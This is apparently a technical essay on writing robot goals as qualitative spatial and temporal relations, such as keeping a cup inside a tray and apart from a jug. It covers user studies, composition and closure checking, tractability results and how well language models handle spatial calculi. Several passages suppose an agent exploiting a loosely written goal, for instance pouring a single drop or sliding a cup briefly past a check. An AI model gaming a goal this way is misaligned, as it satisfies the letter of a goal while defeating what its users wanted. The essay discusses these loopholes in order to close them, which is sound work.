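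PARCC leaves out the relations for overlapping and being part of something, because solid objects do not overlap. A PARCC goal can still place the red objects inside a four-walled box by excluding any arrangement in which a red object lies north, south, east or west of all the walls. This works because an upright rectangle outside the box must lie wholly beyond one of its sides.

The language covers only axis-aligned rectangles on a flat surface. It cannot express distances, so DR_E holds whether the gap is a millimetre or a metre, and it cannot express counts, such as "at most three cans". Cuellar and colleagues note that a third dimension would require a model of stacking and stability. They also tested PARCC with 35 people, who conveyed the rules more completely through demonstrations than through the formulas they wrote.

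### What geometry leaves out

Relations between pairs of objects are not enough to describe a stack's stability, which depends on everything in the stack. *A Qualitative Model for Reasoning about Path and Support* (Jaiswal and Falomir, 2026) describes a solver for Camelot Jr., a puzzle in which the player builds a bridge of blocks between two towers. The solver gives each block a qualitative label, such as "horizontal inverted", and requires suitable support beneath it. Another block can rest on a flat surface but not on a ramp.

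A structure can satisfy these rules and still fall over, so the solver also calculates a centre of mass for each block together with everything that rests on it:

centre of mass = sum of (weight × horizontal position) ÷ total weight

The structure is stable if, for every block, this point lies between the left and right ends of the support underneath.

Suppose a plank 3 units long has only its leftmost unit resting on a tower. The support runs from 0 to 1, but the plank's centre of mass is at 1.5, so the plank tips. If four more units of block are stacked on the plank above the tower, centred at 0.5, and each unit weighs the same, the combined centre of mass is (3 × 1.5 + 4 × 0.5) ÷ 7, or about 0.93, so the structure stands. The plank's contact with the tower and its overhang are the same in both cases, so a predicate On(plank, tower) based on contact has the same value in both. A checker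 that evaluates it as the gripper lets go could accept a plank that is about to fall. Jaiswal and Falomir test stability only after the solver has placed every block, because a later block may act as a counterweight.

RCC-8 also cannot distinguish an apple in an open bowl from one leaning against the outside. In both cases the apple touches the bowl without overlapping its material, so the relation is EC. A designer can instead compare the apple with the bowl's convex hull, which is the bowl with its hollow filled in. Dylla and colleagues list extensions of RCC with 15, 23 or 62 relations for regions with hollows. But a goal that uses the hull would also be met by an apple that a gripper is holding inside the bowl, and would not be met by one on top of a heap that rises above the rim, although most people would say that this apple is in the bowl.

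The psychologists Kenny Coventry and Simon Garrod, with several colleagues, studied how people use "in" and "on". In some experiments, people judged descriptions of a ball on top of a pile in a container. They accepted "in" more readily if the ball seemed likely to move with the container, and less readily if a string from above appeared to control it. People were also more willing to say that a solid object on top of a pile was in a bowl than in a jug, which normally holds liquid.

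The word "in" partly expresses an expectation about what would happen if someone moved the container. A predicate computed only from the positions of objects in one state cannot test this, but a robot could lift a bowl and check whether the apple in it comes too.

Relations also don't specify amounts. Water is inside a glass whether the glass is full or holds a single drop, so a robot with the goal Inside(water, glass) could pour one drop and stop. To prevent this, the goal can require a measured level, or require the water to reach a line drawn on the glass.

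A goal that uses "left" needs a frame of reference, which people often leave unstated. A cup that a guest sees to the left of a jug is to the right of it for someone across the table. *A Spatial Reasoning Framework for Commonsense Reasoning in Visually Intelligent Agents* (Chiatti, Bardaro and colleagues) distinguishes directions fixed by a map, by an object's own orientation and by an observer's viewpoint. Its method, developed for a robot that inspects offices for hazards, takes the direction from the robot to the reference object, turns the object's bounding box by the smallest angle that lines it up with that direction, and defines left, right, front and back from the turned box.

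Evaluating Left(cup, jug) from the robot's current position is useful for describing what a moving robot sees. In a goal, however, it creates a loophole, because the robot can make the relation true by driving round the table without touching the cup. Specifying "left as seen from the guest's chair" removes that option.

### The cost of finer relations

Finer relations exclude more unwanted states, but also more wanted ones. When the jug is on its target, the cup's centre can lie anywhere within an area of 272 square cm, and further requirements reduce that area by very different amounts.

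| Additional requirement | Area for the cup's centre |
|---|---|
| None | 272 square cm |
| The cup's centre is to the left of the jug's ({NW, W, SW} for points) | 247 square cm |
| The whole cup is to the left of the jug (any combination of the NW, W and SW tiles) | 176 square cm |
| The whole cup is in the W tile | 16 square cm |
| The cup's centre is within 2 cm of its target | 12.6 square cm |

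The W tile allows little more room than the 2 cm tolerance. It is only as tall as the jug is wide, so the cup's centre can be at most 1 cm above or below the jug's. Someone who chose this relation to mean only that the cup's centre is left of the jug's would wrongly reject 231 of the 247 square cm of good positions.

OPRA has an adjustable resolution, m. With m = 2, the narrowest set of relations for "roughly in front" covers the front line and the quarters on either side, or 180° in total. The equivalent set spans 90° with m = 4 and 45° with m = 8. Over the same steps, the number of base relations, (4m)² + 4m, grows from 72 to 272 to 1,056. The right resolution depends on the task. Mossakowski and Moratz describe simulations that use m = 2 for street networks, where going straight on and turning at right angles matter most, and m = 4 for ships that must avoid each other.

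Distance can have adjustable resolution too. The version of OPRA in *Qualitative shape representation based on the qualitative relative direction and distance calculus* (2014) divides the plane into 4m sectors of direction and 2m bands of distance. Moratz describes finer distinctions as a "stepwise transition to quantitative knowledge". With enough sectors and bands, each relation describes a small cell near the reference object and works much like a target with a tolerance. But the cell moves with the reference object. If someone pushes the jug 3 cm up the tray, the W tile moves up with it, while a target at (8, 15) stays put.

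An author can use different resolutions within one goal. The cup may need a precise position relative to its saucer, but only a rough one relative to the jug. A finer relation can reject some acceptable states, but it is worth using when the author can name an unwanted state that the coarser one would accept.

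## Getting the relations from people: what is left out

Someone specifying a goal can exclude only the unwanted states they think of. How many they think of depends partly on how they convey the goal. People can write relations in a formal language, describe them in ordinary words for a program to translate, or arrange objects and let a program infer the relations. Cuellar and colleagues, whose PARCC language combines contact with compass directions, had the same people do all three.

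### Packing a box in three ways

The 35 participants arranged red, green and blue rectangles on a screen showing a table with an open box on it. After five practice arrangements, they all saw the same eight finished layouts, which Cuellar and colleagues had generated to satisfy 12 PARCC formulas. The participants did not see the formulas. They made eight layouts of their own, following every pattern they had noticed, and described the patterns in their own words. After that, they learned PARCC and wrote a specification in it.

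The table gives the percentage of participants for whom each rule turned up in each form.

| Rules | Inferred from their layouts | In their own words | Written in PARCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| One colour lies north or east of another (3 rules) | 100% | 94% | 80–86% |
| Every block touches another of its colour (3 rules) | 100% | 83% | 20% |
| Every block sits in a corner formed by other blocks or walls (3 rules) | 88–91% | 63% | 6–9% |
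| Every block is inside the box (3 rules) | 74–88% | 3% | 0–3% |

Almost nobody mentioned that the blocks belong in the box, perhaps because it seemed too obvious, but people's layouts showed it. The descriptions were also imprecise. Several people wrote that blocks were "clustering" around a corner, but some of them always put the blocks against the walls and others only put them nearby.

A solver then produced one layout from each participant's inferred specification and one from the specification they had written. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how well each layout matched the patterns in their own. Ratings were significantly above the midpoint for the inferred specifications (p = 5.1 × 10⁻⁸) and significantly below it for the written ones (p = 3.8 × 10⁻⁷). People tended to reject layouts optimized for their own written rules because those rules allowed too much. The solver produced these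 layouts just by placing blocks where the rules permitted, without searching for loopholes.

The participants had only just met PARCC, so the last column shows results for beginners. The inferred layout always appeared on the left, which could have influenced the ratings. The comparison also favours demonstrations, because someone who copied the eight layouts would convey all 12 rules without having noticed them. Nobody tried to specify the goal as target positions, so the study compares only ways of obtaining relations and doesn't test relations against distances.

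### Telling rules from coincidences

The inference starts from a long list of candidate rules, each a single relation or several joined by "or". A template shortens the list by requiring every relation in a rule to concern the same class of objects, and by not mixing contact with separation. The program drops any candidate that fails in one of the person's eight layouts, and skips any that follows from a rule it has already kept. On average it checked about 49,000 candidates in 4.5 seconds. A looser template raised this to about 470,000 candidates and a minute of computing, but produced the same specification for every participant.

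Some of the surviving rules hold by accident. To find them, the program makes 100 random layouts by copying the person's layouts and moving each object to a random point. It then calculates q, the share of relevant objects in the random layouts that satisfy the rule, and never sets q below 0.01. If the person placed n such objects across the eight layouts, the probability that all of them satisfied the rule by accident is

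p = qⁿ

The program keeps a rule if p is below 0.05, and joins the rules it keeps with "and". The formula treats the objects as independent, which Cuellar and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic.

The cutoff can remove a rule that the person intended. Suppose the strip of table north of the box makes up a tenth of the available space. A randomly placed block lands outside the strip nine times out of ten, so q is 0.9 for the rule "no red block lies north of all the walls". With two red blocks in each of the eight layouts, p is 0.9¹⁶, or about 0.19, and the program discards the rule. It keeps the rule if each layout has four red blocks, because p is then 0.9³², or about 0.03. Keeping the red blocks inside the box takes four such rules, one for each direction. This may be why the inference recovered the box rules less often than the others, although a single block left outside the box in one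 layout would also have removed them.

A lower cutoff would lose more real rules and leave an agent more freedom, while a higher one would admit more coincidences and make the agent reject layouts the person would have accepted. With 49,000 candidates, some coincidences could pass even at 0.05, and the recovery rates in the table do not include them.

Random layouts were an adequate substitute for the layouts people make without instructions. For 15 of the participants, the program replaced the random layouts with the 100 practice layouts made by the other 20. Ratings of the inferred layouts did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.87). Inference from demonstrations had also worked in earlier research by Shah, Kamath and colleagues. *Bayesian Inference of Temporal Task Specifications from Demonstrations* reports more than 90% similarity between inferred and true specifications,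 both in a synthetic task and in setting a real table.

### One demonstration and a series of questions

Eight demonstrations are a lot to ask for, but a single demonstration is consistent with many goals. Someone who places a triangle between a circle and a square may want it close to both, or to the right of the circle, or may not care about the square. In *Discovering Generalizable Spatial Goal Representations via Graph-based Active Reward Learning*, Netanyahu, Shu and colleagues (2022) narrow down the possibilities by asking yes-or-no questions.

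Their method, GEM, represents the goal as a graph whose links join the pairs of objects that matter. Each link has a learned reward r that depends on the states of its two objects, and the total reward is the average over the set of links E:

R = (1/|E|) × sum of r(xᵢ, xⱼ) over all links

GEM begins with a link between every pair and fits the rewards to the demonstration. It then repeats four steps:

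1. It proposes a change. It may add or remove a link, or change whether a link ignores direction (so that one object can circle the other) or ignores distance.
2. It retrains the reward to fit the proposal.
3. It moves the objects to a state that scores high under the new reward and low under the old one.
4. It asks the person whether this state is acceptable. If so, it adopts the proposal. If not, it goes back to the previous reward and stores the state as a bad example.

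To test whether the square matters, for instance, GEM can move the square far away and ask.

Netanyahu and colleagues first tried GEM on eight simulated tasks, with a program answering its questions. The reward learned from the demonstration alone failed in new scenes, but it improved greatly after GEM asked questions. Versions of GEM that never changed the graph, or never ignored distance or direction, succeeded on only some tasks. In a ninth task, three people answered 30 questions each, taking about a minute per question. GEM correctly found that only the distance between one pair of circles mattered. It clearly outperformed ReQueST, an earlier method that also asks questions, but this result comes from one task and three people.

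GEM treats one "yes" as permission for a whole class of states. Suppose it moves the jug on the tray 3 cm further from the cup and the author accepts the result. The author could give that answer if the jug were irrelevant, but also if the jug must not touch the cup. If GEM removes the link between jug and cup, an agent may later push the two together. GEM can restore a link in a later round, but in the tests with simulated answers it used the accepted graph with the fewest links, which leaves the agent the most freedom.

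GEM also learns more than relations. Its graph records which pairs matter, but the reward on each link is a learned, graded function whose errors an agent could exploit.

### Learning what "north of" means

Even an explicit relation may be ambiguous. In *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward*, Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues (2018) gave agents instructions such as putting a red circle north of a blue square on a grid. It was unclear whether a block in the top right corner is north of one in the bottom left, so they arbitrarily decided that only the cell directly above would count. The agents had to learn this meaning from examples.

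A reward model was trained on examples of instructions paired with finished layouts, with the states that the agent reached as counterexamples. Agents trained with this model succeeded 99.5% of the time, compared with 99.9% for the best agents trained on a hand-programmed reward. The best results required more than 100,000 examples, and with 8,000 the agents succeeded only 60% of the time.

Early in training, the reward model had a false-positive rate of 20 to 50%. The agents still learned the task, and Bahdanau and colleagues suspect that these early false positives helped. Training the reward model on the agent's own states as counterexamples can close a loophole once the agent has found it. But a competent agent also produces correct layouts, which should not serve as counterexamples, so the researchers left out the 75% of states that the model rated highest. This filter could also remove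 the states that exploit a loophole, because the model rates those highly too.

### Translating instructions into formulas

Language models make it possible to write a goal in ordinary words and still get a formula. Luo, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *NL2SpaTiaL*, translate instructions into SpaTiaL, a logic that combines spatial relations with operators such as "always" and "eventually". An instruction to keep a red block above a blue one and touching a green one, from step 5 to step 20, becomes

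always[5, 20] ( Above(red, blue) and Touch(red, green) )

A model that writes such a formula directly has to work out the meaning and keep track of the brackets at the same time, and its accuracy falls sharply as nesting gets deeper. Luo and colleagues instead train the model to output a tree, here with "always" at the top, "and" below it, and the two relations at the ends of the branches. A program checks the tree (for example, that "always" has a time interval and exactly one branch) and then writes out the formula. Models with 3.8 to 14 billion parameters did better with trees than with direct output at various depths of nesting. Models trained on 600 examples to output trees outperformed models trained on five times as many to write formulas directly.

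The tree rules out syntax errors, but a well-formed formula can still have the wrong meaning. In one of the paper's worked examples, the instruction forbids a red and a blue block from being close together once 10 seconds have passed. The translation requires only that they be apart at some moment between 10 and 20 seconds, so a robot could separate them briefly and then push them together again. The translation also turns "keep it above the blue block" into a condition that has to hold only once.

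*ReasonSTL* (2026), a system for a related logic, also makes errors of scope. In one reported case, the model moved an "if … then" outside the "always" that should have contained it. In the tray example, the intended rule might be "always, if the cup is on the tray, it is apart from the jug". The error would change this to "if the cup is on the tray, it is always apart from the jug". If the cup starts on the table, the condition is false at the start, so the formula holds whatever the robot does afterwards.

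These are failures to translate what the instruction contains. Luo and colleagues' data cannot be used to study what people leave out, because the instructions were generated from the formulas. A program generates a random formula, fixed templates turn it into stiff English, and a language model that is given the formula paraphrases the result. Every relation in the formula therefore has a counterpart in the original English. In the packing study, by contrast, 97% of descriptions lacked the box rules, so even a perfect translator would have produced formulas without them.

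### Can a reader see what is missing?

Each missing relation enlarges the goal set. If the person specifying the tray goal forgets DC(cup, jug), the area where the cup's centre may lie grows from 272 to 484 square cm with the jug on its target. Some of the extra positions put the cup on top of the jug. The goal alone gives an agent no reason to prefer these positions, but the agent may prefer them if they save effort. In Netanyahu and colleagues' tests, agents lost 0.02 for each unit of distance they displaced an object. Under such a penalty, an object with no required relations stays where it is, even if the person wanted it moved.

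Distance goals also leave things out. A sum of distances to target positions includes nothing about the box, or about whether the cup and the jug may touch. But if the targets come from a good layout, an agent that reaches them satisfies these relations anyway, including the ones nobody thought to mention, so in this respect a distance goal leaves out less. However, it doesn't indicate which relations matter, and this causes trouble when the agent can't reach the targets exactly, as with the cup that overhangs the tray. Fixed targets are also hard to reuse. The packing study had between two and four blocks of each colour, so one list of targets could not have worked for every box.

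The best evidence on whether people notice what a goal leaves out is discouraging, although defenders of relational goals can reply that the omissions are at least visible. Anyone who reads the tray goal's three relations can notice that none of them puts the cup on the left. The evidence comes from *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023), in which 62 people checked formulas in signal temporal logic, which describes how measured quantities may change over time. The formulas restricted the movements of a team playing capture the flag on a grid. Participants had to decide whether every plan that satisfied the formula would win, some would lose, or no plan could satisfy it.

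Participants were right 45% of the time on average. Half of the formulas guaranteed a win, so someone who always gave that answer would have scored about 50%. When a formula allowed the team to lose, participants were wrong more often than right. Siu and colleagues suggest that people looked for one winning plan instead of considering all the plans the formula allowed. Presenting the formulas as English text or as decision trees made no significant difference. People familiar with formal methods did better, but they were as confident when wrong as when right.

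This experiment shows only that readers can miss the gaps in a readable formula. It does not show that relations are harder to check than distances, because the formulas were about movement over time, which is probably harder to judge than a static arrangement, and nobody checked an equivalent distance reward. Reading formulas may still be easier than writing them. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) studied students and researchers who already knew a similar logic. As Siu and colleagues summarize it, the participants made many mistakes when turning English into formulas but tended to do well when turning formulas into English.

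Relational goals do have a practical advantage here, because a program can list the relations they omit. In the packing task, the three colours and the walls form six pairs. The rules that most participants wrote in PARCC cover the three pairs of colours but omit the three that pair a colour with the walls. A program could report those three missing relations and ask about each. It could also show the author a layout that satisfies the rules as written, much as GEM does with its questions. Siu and colleagues recommend presenting examples alongside specifications, and the packing study's participants did recognize poor layouts that came from their own rules. However, a list of missing relations covers only what the calculus can express. For the tray goal in RCC-8, the list would be empty because all three pairs have a relation, so it would not remind the author that the cup might end up on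 the wrong side of the jug.

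## Checking a goal by composing its relations

The relations written in a goal can imply others that its author left out. If the cup is inside the tray and the tray is clear of the table's edge, the cup is clear of the edge too. A relation calculus lets a program draw such conclusions before any robot moves. The program can also find contradictions in a goal and list the kinds of arrangement that the goal permits.

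A list of separate predicates allows none of this. If two of them can never both be true, the success checker returns "false" in every state, and an engineer may well blame the robot's training.

### Three cases on the tray

Suppose the table has a strip along its edge where people might knock things off, and a heated mat lies partly under the tray. All relations are between outlines seen from above. A program composes two relations by looking them up in a composition table, which has 8 × 8 = 64 entries for RCC-8. Renz and Nebel (1998) print the full RCC-8 table in *On the Complexity of Qualitative Spatial Reasoning*.

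Suppose a goal includes NTPP(cup, tray) and DC(tray, strip). The composition table entry for NTPP followed by DC contains only DC, so the cup must be apart from the strip. This is because every point of the cup's outline is also in the tray, and the tray shares no point with the strip.

Now someone adds EC(cup, strip), so that a guest can reach the cup. The relation between cup and strip must then belong to both {DC} and {EC}. No relation is in both sets, so no arrangement satisfies the goal. If nobody notices, what the robot does depends on how it is rewarded. If it is rewarded only for achieving the whole goal, it never receives a reward. If it is rewarded for each relation separately, it can still be rewarded for two of the three, but the author doesn't control which one it breaks. It could slide the tray over the strip, or take the cup off the tray and stand it next to the strip.

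The result for the mat is less definite. Given NTPP(cup, tray) and PO(tray, mat), the table allows five relations between cup and mat: DC, EC, PO, TPP and NTPP. It excludes EQ, TPPi and NTPPi because they would put the whole mat within the cup's outline, and therefore within the tray's, but PO(tray, mat) requires part of the mat to lie outside the tray.

Of the 64 entries, 27 leave only one possible relation, although 15 of these are trivial because one of the two relations being composed is EQ. Three entries exclude nothing, and one of them applies to any two objects on the same tray. NTPP(cup, tray) and NTPP(jug, tray) imply nothing about how the cup and the jug are related, so if the author leaves DC(cup, jug) out of the goal, it cannot be inferred from them.

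### Algebraic closure

With more objects, a conclusion about one pair can lead to conclusions about others. The standard method, algebraic closure (many papers call it path consistency), repeats one step for every three objects A, B and C:

R(A, C) ← R(A, C) ∩ ( R(A, B) ∘ R(B, C) )

R(A, C) is the set of relations still possible between A and C, and ∘ is composition. The step removes any relation from R(A, C) that is inconsistent with R(A, B) and R(B, C). If either of those two sets contains several relations, the program composes each relation in R(A, B) with each in R(B, C) and takes the union of the results.

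Suppose several people contribute to a goal that requires the cup to be inside its saucer (NTPP), the saucer inside the tray (NTPP), the tray apart from the strip (DC), and the cup touching or partly overlapping the strip ({EC, PO}). Closure shows in two steps that these requirements are inconsistent.

| Pair | Possible before | Composition | Possible after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saucer and strip | all eight | NTPP ∘ DC = {DC}, through the tray | {DC} |
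| Cup and strip | {EC, PO} | NTPP ∘ DC = {DC}, through the saucer | none |

Each of the four requirements is reasonable by itself, and dropping any one of them removes the contradiction, so a human reader can easily miss it.

Renz and Nebel (2011), in *Efficient Methods for Qualitative Spatial Reasoning*, keep a queue of triples to check. Whenever the set for a pair shrinks, the program puts the triples that depend on that pair back in the queue. Each set can shrink at most eight times, n objects form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and each change adds about 2n triples, so the running time grows with n³. Twice as many objects take about eight times as long.

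Closure never discards a relation that could hold, as long as the composition table is complete. An empty set therefore proves a contradiction. But a contradiction does not always produce an empty set, because closure checks only three objects at a time. Dylla and colleagues give an example with points that can occupy only three places. Four points in strict order cannot fit, but closure does not detect this because any three of them can.

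RCC-8 has such cases even though its regions have unlimited room. One example is a goal for five mats, A to E, treated as a ring in which A is next to both B and E. The goal allows {NTPP, NTPPi} between neighbours, so one must lie inside the other, in either order. All other pairs must partly overlap. Mat B cannot lie inside A and also contain C, because C would then be inside A instead of partly overlapping it. So B must either lie inside both its neighbours or contain both, and the same goes for every mat. Inner and outer mats would therefore have to alternate round the ring, which is impossible with five. Closure removes nothing, because every permitted relation is possible within each group of three.

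Renz and Nebel (1998) use this kind of nesting to show that the general problem is hard. They represent a true-or-false value with two regions, X and Y, where "X inside Y" means true and "Y inside X" means false. A region nested with two others that partly overlap must lie inside both or contain both, which copies a value from one pair to another. If each of three regions is nested with the other two, they cannot form a cycle in which each lies inside the next, so the three values cannot all be the same. With these two devices, a network can encode a logic puzzle, already known to be hard, in which every group of three values must include a true and a false.

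### Which goals are quick to check

Deciding whether an RCC-8 network has a solution is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast for every network. Finding one would also provide fast methods for many other problems.

Most goals people would write for a tray avoid the difficulty. Renz and Nebel identify 148 of the 256 possible sets of relations for which closure is enough. If a network uses only these sets and closure leaves no set empty, a solution exists. The 148 include all eight base relations, as well as {DC, EC} and the robot waiter's {PO, TPP, NTPP} for a cup on a table. Adding any other set to the collection makes the problem NP-complete again. Two other collections, with 160 and 158 sets, have the same property. *Maximal Tractable Fragments of the Region Connection Calculus* (Renz, 1999) proves that no other collection containing all the base relations does.

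Seventy-six sets belong to none of the three collections. All but four of them allow either region to lie inside the other but rule out partial overlap, as in the ring of mats. An author who specifies which object goes inside the other will rarely need these sets.

If a network contains difficult sets, a program splits each one into easier pieces and tries the pieces in turn, running closure after each choice. Splitting into base relations gives an average of 4 pieces per set, while splitting into members of the 148 gives 1.4375. Ten objects have 45 pairs, so the worst case is 4⁴⁵, or about 10²⁷, combinations with base relations and 1.4375⁴⁵, or about 12 million, with the larger pieces. The larger pieces made the search significantly faster in Renz and Nebel's experiments, though the savings were not on that scale. By combining several search strategies, they solved almost all the apparently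 hard random networks up to a certain size.

Relations of direction are harder to check. Closure still decides every network of base relations for cardinal directions between points, and for the rectangle and block algebras. But the survey by Dylla and colleagues lists many calculi for which it does not, including OPRA, which can state that two chairs face each other. Even at OPRA's coarsest resolution, with one base relation for each specified pair, the problem is NP-hard, and the only general method in the survey is to solve systems of polynomial equations and inequalities. The same is true of the dipole calculus, which relates directed line segments, and of the double-cross calculus, which locates a point relative to a line between two others. An author who uses these calculi can still run closure and trust any contradiction it finds, but if it finds none, the goal may still be impossible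 to satisfy.

Checking each calculus separately can also miss contradictions between them. Suppose a goal includes the RCC-8 relation NTPP(cup, tray), which places the cup strictly inside the tray, and a direction relation that places the whole cup north of the tray. Each network has a solution on its own, but no arrangement satisfies both. A checker needs extra rules that connect the calculi, for example that two regions cannot overlap if one is wholly north of the other.

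### Listing what a goal permits

A goal without contradictions may still accept states that its author would reject. To see how to find such states, suppose the author put the mat there to keep the tea warm, but wrote only NTPP(cup, tray) and PO(tray, mat).

| Cup and mat | Arrangement | Would the author accept it? |
|---|---|---|
| DC | the cup stands away from the mat | no |
| EC | the cup's outline touches the mat's edge from outside | no |
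| PO | part of the cup is above the mat | perhaps |
| TPP | the whole cup is above the mat, up to its edge | yes |
| NTPP | the whole cup is above the mat, clear of its edge | yes |

After seeing the list, the author can add {TPP, NTPP}(cup, mat). The same procedure works for any number of objects:

1. Write a set of relations for every pair, using all eight for pairs that the goal doesn't mention.
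2. Run closure. If a set becomes empty, the goal contradicts itself.
3. Choose a pair with several relations left, keep one of them, and run closure again. Continue until every pair has exactly one relation.
4. Go back and try the other choices until none remain.
5. Show the author an example of each complete set, and ask whether it is acceptable.

According to *Reasoning with Topological and Directional Spatial Information* (2009), once a program has closed a network from one of the three easy collections, it can find the first complete set in time proportional to n². Listing all the complete sets can take much longer because there may be so many.

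With the jug included, the goal is NTPP(cup, tray), NTPP(jug, tray), DC(cup, jug) and PO(tray, mat). The cup and the jug can each have any of five relations to the mat, and all 25 combinations are possible. If the author forgets DC(cup, jug), there are 106 complete sets, 81 more than before. Closure leaves five relations between each object and the mat and all eight between the cup and the jug. That alone would give 5 × 5 × 8 = 200 combinations, but 94 of them contradict themselves. The 81 additional arrangements include several in which the outlines of the cup and jug overlap. An author who overlooks the missing relation in the formula has a good chance of noticing one of those pictures.

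Answering 106 questions is tedious, and each extra object can multiply the number. The author could instead review one pair at a time, which takes 18 questions here (five for each object with the mat and eight for the cup with the jug). This works only if the answers for different pairs don't depend on each other. If the mat has room for only one warm drink, the author may accept the cup above the mat or the jug above the mat, but not both. Choosing a set of relations for each pair separately can't express that. The goal then needs an "or" between two networks, which a program can check one at a time.

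Like GEM, which learns a goal by asking about particular states, this procedure treats one "yes" as approval of a whole class of states. A picture with the cup in the middle of the mat represents every position with the same relations, including ones a millimetre from the edge. The list is better than asking about a few chosen states because it covers every class the calculus can distinguish. It would take an experiment to find out whether people who review such a list write goals that are harder to exploit.

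To check a distance goal, its author can instead draw the target layout and see at once whether anything overlaps. But the drawing shows only the best arrangement, not how the distance sum ranks arrangements that miss the targets. The states that a relational goal accepts fall into a finite number of classes, so its author can in principle review every class.

### Consistent but impossible

Renz and Nebel point out that a region in RCC-8 may have holes and consist of several separate pieces. A goal can therefore pass the check even if it requires a cup to be in two places at once, which is impossible.

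Suppose, for example, that a goal asks for a flat cable between every two of five devices on a table, ten cables in all. Each cable must partly overlap the two devices it connects and be apart from everything else. This goal is consistent in RCC-8 because a cable could consist of two separate pieces, one at each device. If the cables must be unbroken and lie on a flat surface, the goal is impossible because at least two of them would have to cross. In three dimensions, one cable can pass over another, and Schockaert and Li (2014) report in *Realizing RCC8 networks using convex regions* that one-piece regions can always satisfy a consistent RCC-8 network there.

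Many household objects have roughly convex outlines, with no dents. Schockaert and Li prove that convex regions in n dimensions can satisfy any consistent network of up to 2n + 1 regions. On a flat surface that is five regions, enough for the cup, jug, tray, mat and strip. With more than five, some consistent networks have no convex solution in the plane. Deciding whether a network has one is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution.

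Even a solution with convex regions may require sizes that the real objects don't have. In RCC-8, eighteen cups can all be inside the tray and apart from each other. But a cup with a radius of 4 cm covers about 50.3 square cm, so eighteen cover about 905, and the tray has only 900. The heated mat can cause the same problem. If only 6 cm of its width is under the tray, an 8 cm cup cannot be wholly above the mat and wholly inside the tray. TPP and NTPP, the two arrangements the author wants, are still on the list, so adding {TPP, NTPP}(cup, mat) gives a consistent goal that no robot can achieve. If the reward scores each relation separately, the robot can again choose which one to give up.

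To rule this out, someone has to find actual positions for objects of the right shape and size. Dylla and colleagues call this search model generation, and note that it can be harder than deciding whether a solution exists. For a small goal, one working layout is enough to prove that the arrangement can exist. For example, placing the cup at (8, 15) and the jug at (21, 15) satisfies all three relations of the original tray goal. Target positions copied from a real layout are already known to be possible. A planner still has to determine whether a robot can reach the arrangement from where it starts.

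### Language models as checkers

Someone who states a goal in conversation with a language model might ask the same model to check it. In *QSTRBench*, Cohn and Blackwell tested how well 32 models handle the individual steps of such a check. The benchmark has 1,806 questions about nine calculi. Of these, 1,602 ask for a composition, 102 for an inverse, and 102 for the relations that continuous movement can produce next. An answer counts as correct only if it lists every possible relation and no others.

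GPT-5.2 with high reasoning effort did best overall, getting about 92% right in each of three runs. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from early 2024, got 6% right. Results for the best model on each calculus varied widely.

| Calculus | Questions | Best model | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points on a line | 15 | about half the models | all |
| RCC-5 (RCC-8 without the distinctions about touching) | 35 | o3 | all |
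| Cardinal directions for points | 99 | GPT-5.2, Grok 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro | all |
| STAR (directions in numbered sectors) | 99 | GPT-5.2, high effort | all |
| Allen's intervals | 195 | GPT-5.2, high effort | 192–193 |
| INDU (intervals with relative duration) | 675 | GPT-5.2, high effort | 660–664 |
| Nine-intersection model (similar to RCC-8) | 80 | GPT-5.2, high effort | 75–77 |
| RCC-8 | 80 | GPT-5 | 74–77 |
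| RCC-22 (regions with hollows) | 528 | Grok 4 | 415 |

The weakest result, 79% on RCC-22, concerns the kind of relation that could distinguish an apple inside a bowl from one leaning against it.

Composition questions matter most for checking a goal, and GPT-5 did better on them than its RCC-8 total suggests. Over three runs it made 14 mistakes, 13 about continuous movement and one about composition, so it got 191 of 192 compositions right. But closure needs many compositions. Ten objects form 120 groups of three. If a model did one composition for each group, with independent errors at that rate, it would get all 120 right only about half the time.

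The effect of an error also depends on whether it adds or omits a relation. An extra relation makes the author answer a needless question, or hides a contradiction. A missing relation can make a possible goal look contradictory, or remove from the list a state that the agent could later reach. GPT-5's single composition error was an omission, for TPPi followed by NTPP. (The paper gives the missing relation as TPPi, which the composition table doesn't allow there, so it probably means TPP.) Across all nine calculi, GPT-5.2 with high effort omitted an average of 138 of the 7,844 correct relations per run and added 245 wrong ones. Grok 4 omitted 331 and added 76. Most models omitted more than they added.

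The newest model tested dates from December 2025, and Cohn and Blackwell did not ask any model to check a whole network for contradictions. There is little reason to rely on a model for this step, because GQR and SparQ, two free programs for qualitative reasoning, would answer every question in the benchmark correctly. One run of GPT-5.2 with high effort cost about $77. It is better for the model to translate the author's words into relations and for one of these programs to compose them. Cohn and Blackwell report that this arrangement markedly improved results on StepGame, an earlier benchmark about directions. They also warn that a single mistranslated statement can make the program's answer wrong, and that longer descriptions increase this risk.

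## Goals about the course of an action: order, duration and prohibitions

The tray goal describes a single moment, so a robot could satisfy it even after taking the jug off the tray, swinging it over a guest's laptop and putting it back. The robot could also satisfy the goal by accident. If the jug is on its target at (21, 15) and a cup slides up the tray along x = 8 at 50 cm per second, the cup stays inside the tray and clear of the jug for 22 cm. All three relations then hold for 0.44 seconds before the cup reaches the far edge, and a checker that declares success as soon as they hold will accept this. A distance goal has the same weakness, since the distance sum is 0 when the cup passes over its target at (8, 15).

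### Always, eventually and until

Temporal logic deals with such cases by evaluating a goal over a sequence of states instead of one state. Three operators do most of the work:

- always φ: the condition φ holds now and in every later state.
- eventually φ: φ holds now or in some later state.
- φ until ψ: ψ holds now or in some later state, and φ holds in every state before that.

Brackets after an operator limit it to a period of time. If G stands for the three relations of the tray goal, a version with a one-second hold and a rule that the jug never leaves the tray is

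eventually always[0, 1 s] G
and always NTPP(jug, tray)

The first line requires some moment after which the relations hold for a full second. This rejects the cup that slides at 50 cm per second, but at 20 cm per second the cup takes 1.1 seconds to cross, so it passes and then falls off. If the author wants the cup to stay, the hold should cover the last second of the recording, which ends at time T:

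always[T − 1 s, T] G

The second line works only if the jug starts on the tray. Otherwise it is false from the first state and nothing the robot does can make it true. An author who wants the robot to put the jug there, and then leave it there, can write

always ( NTPP(jug, tray) → always NTPP(jug, tray) )

where the arrow means "if … then". The relations still ignore height, so a robot could lift the jug half a metre straight up without breaking the rule. Preventing that takes a predicate for contact.

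"Until" expresses order. For example, Upright(jug) until Above(jug, cup) forbids the robot to tilt the jug before it is over the cup.

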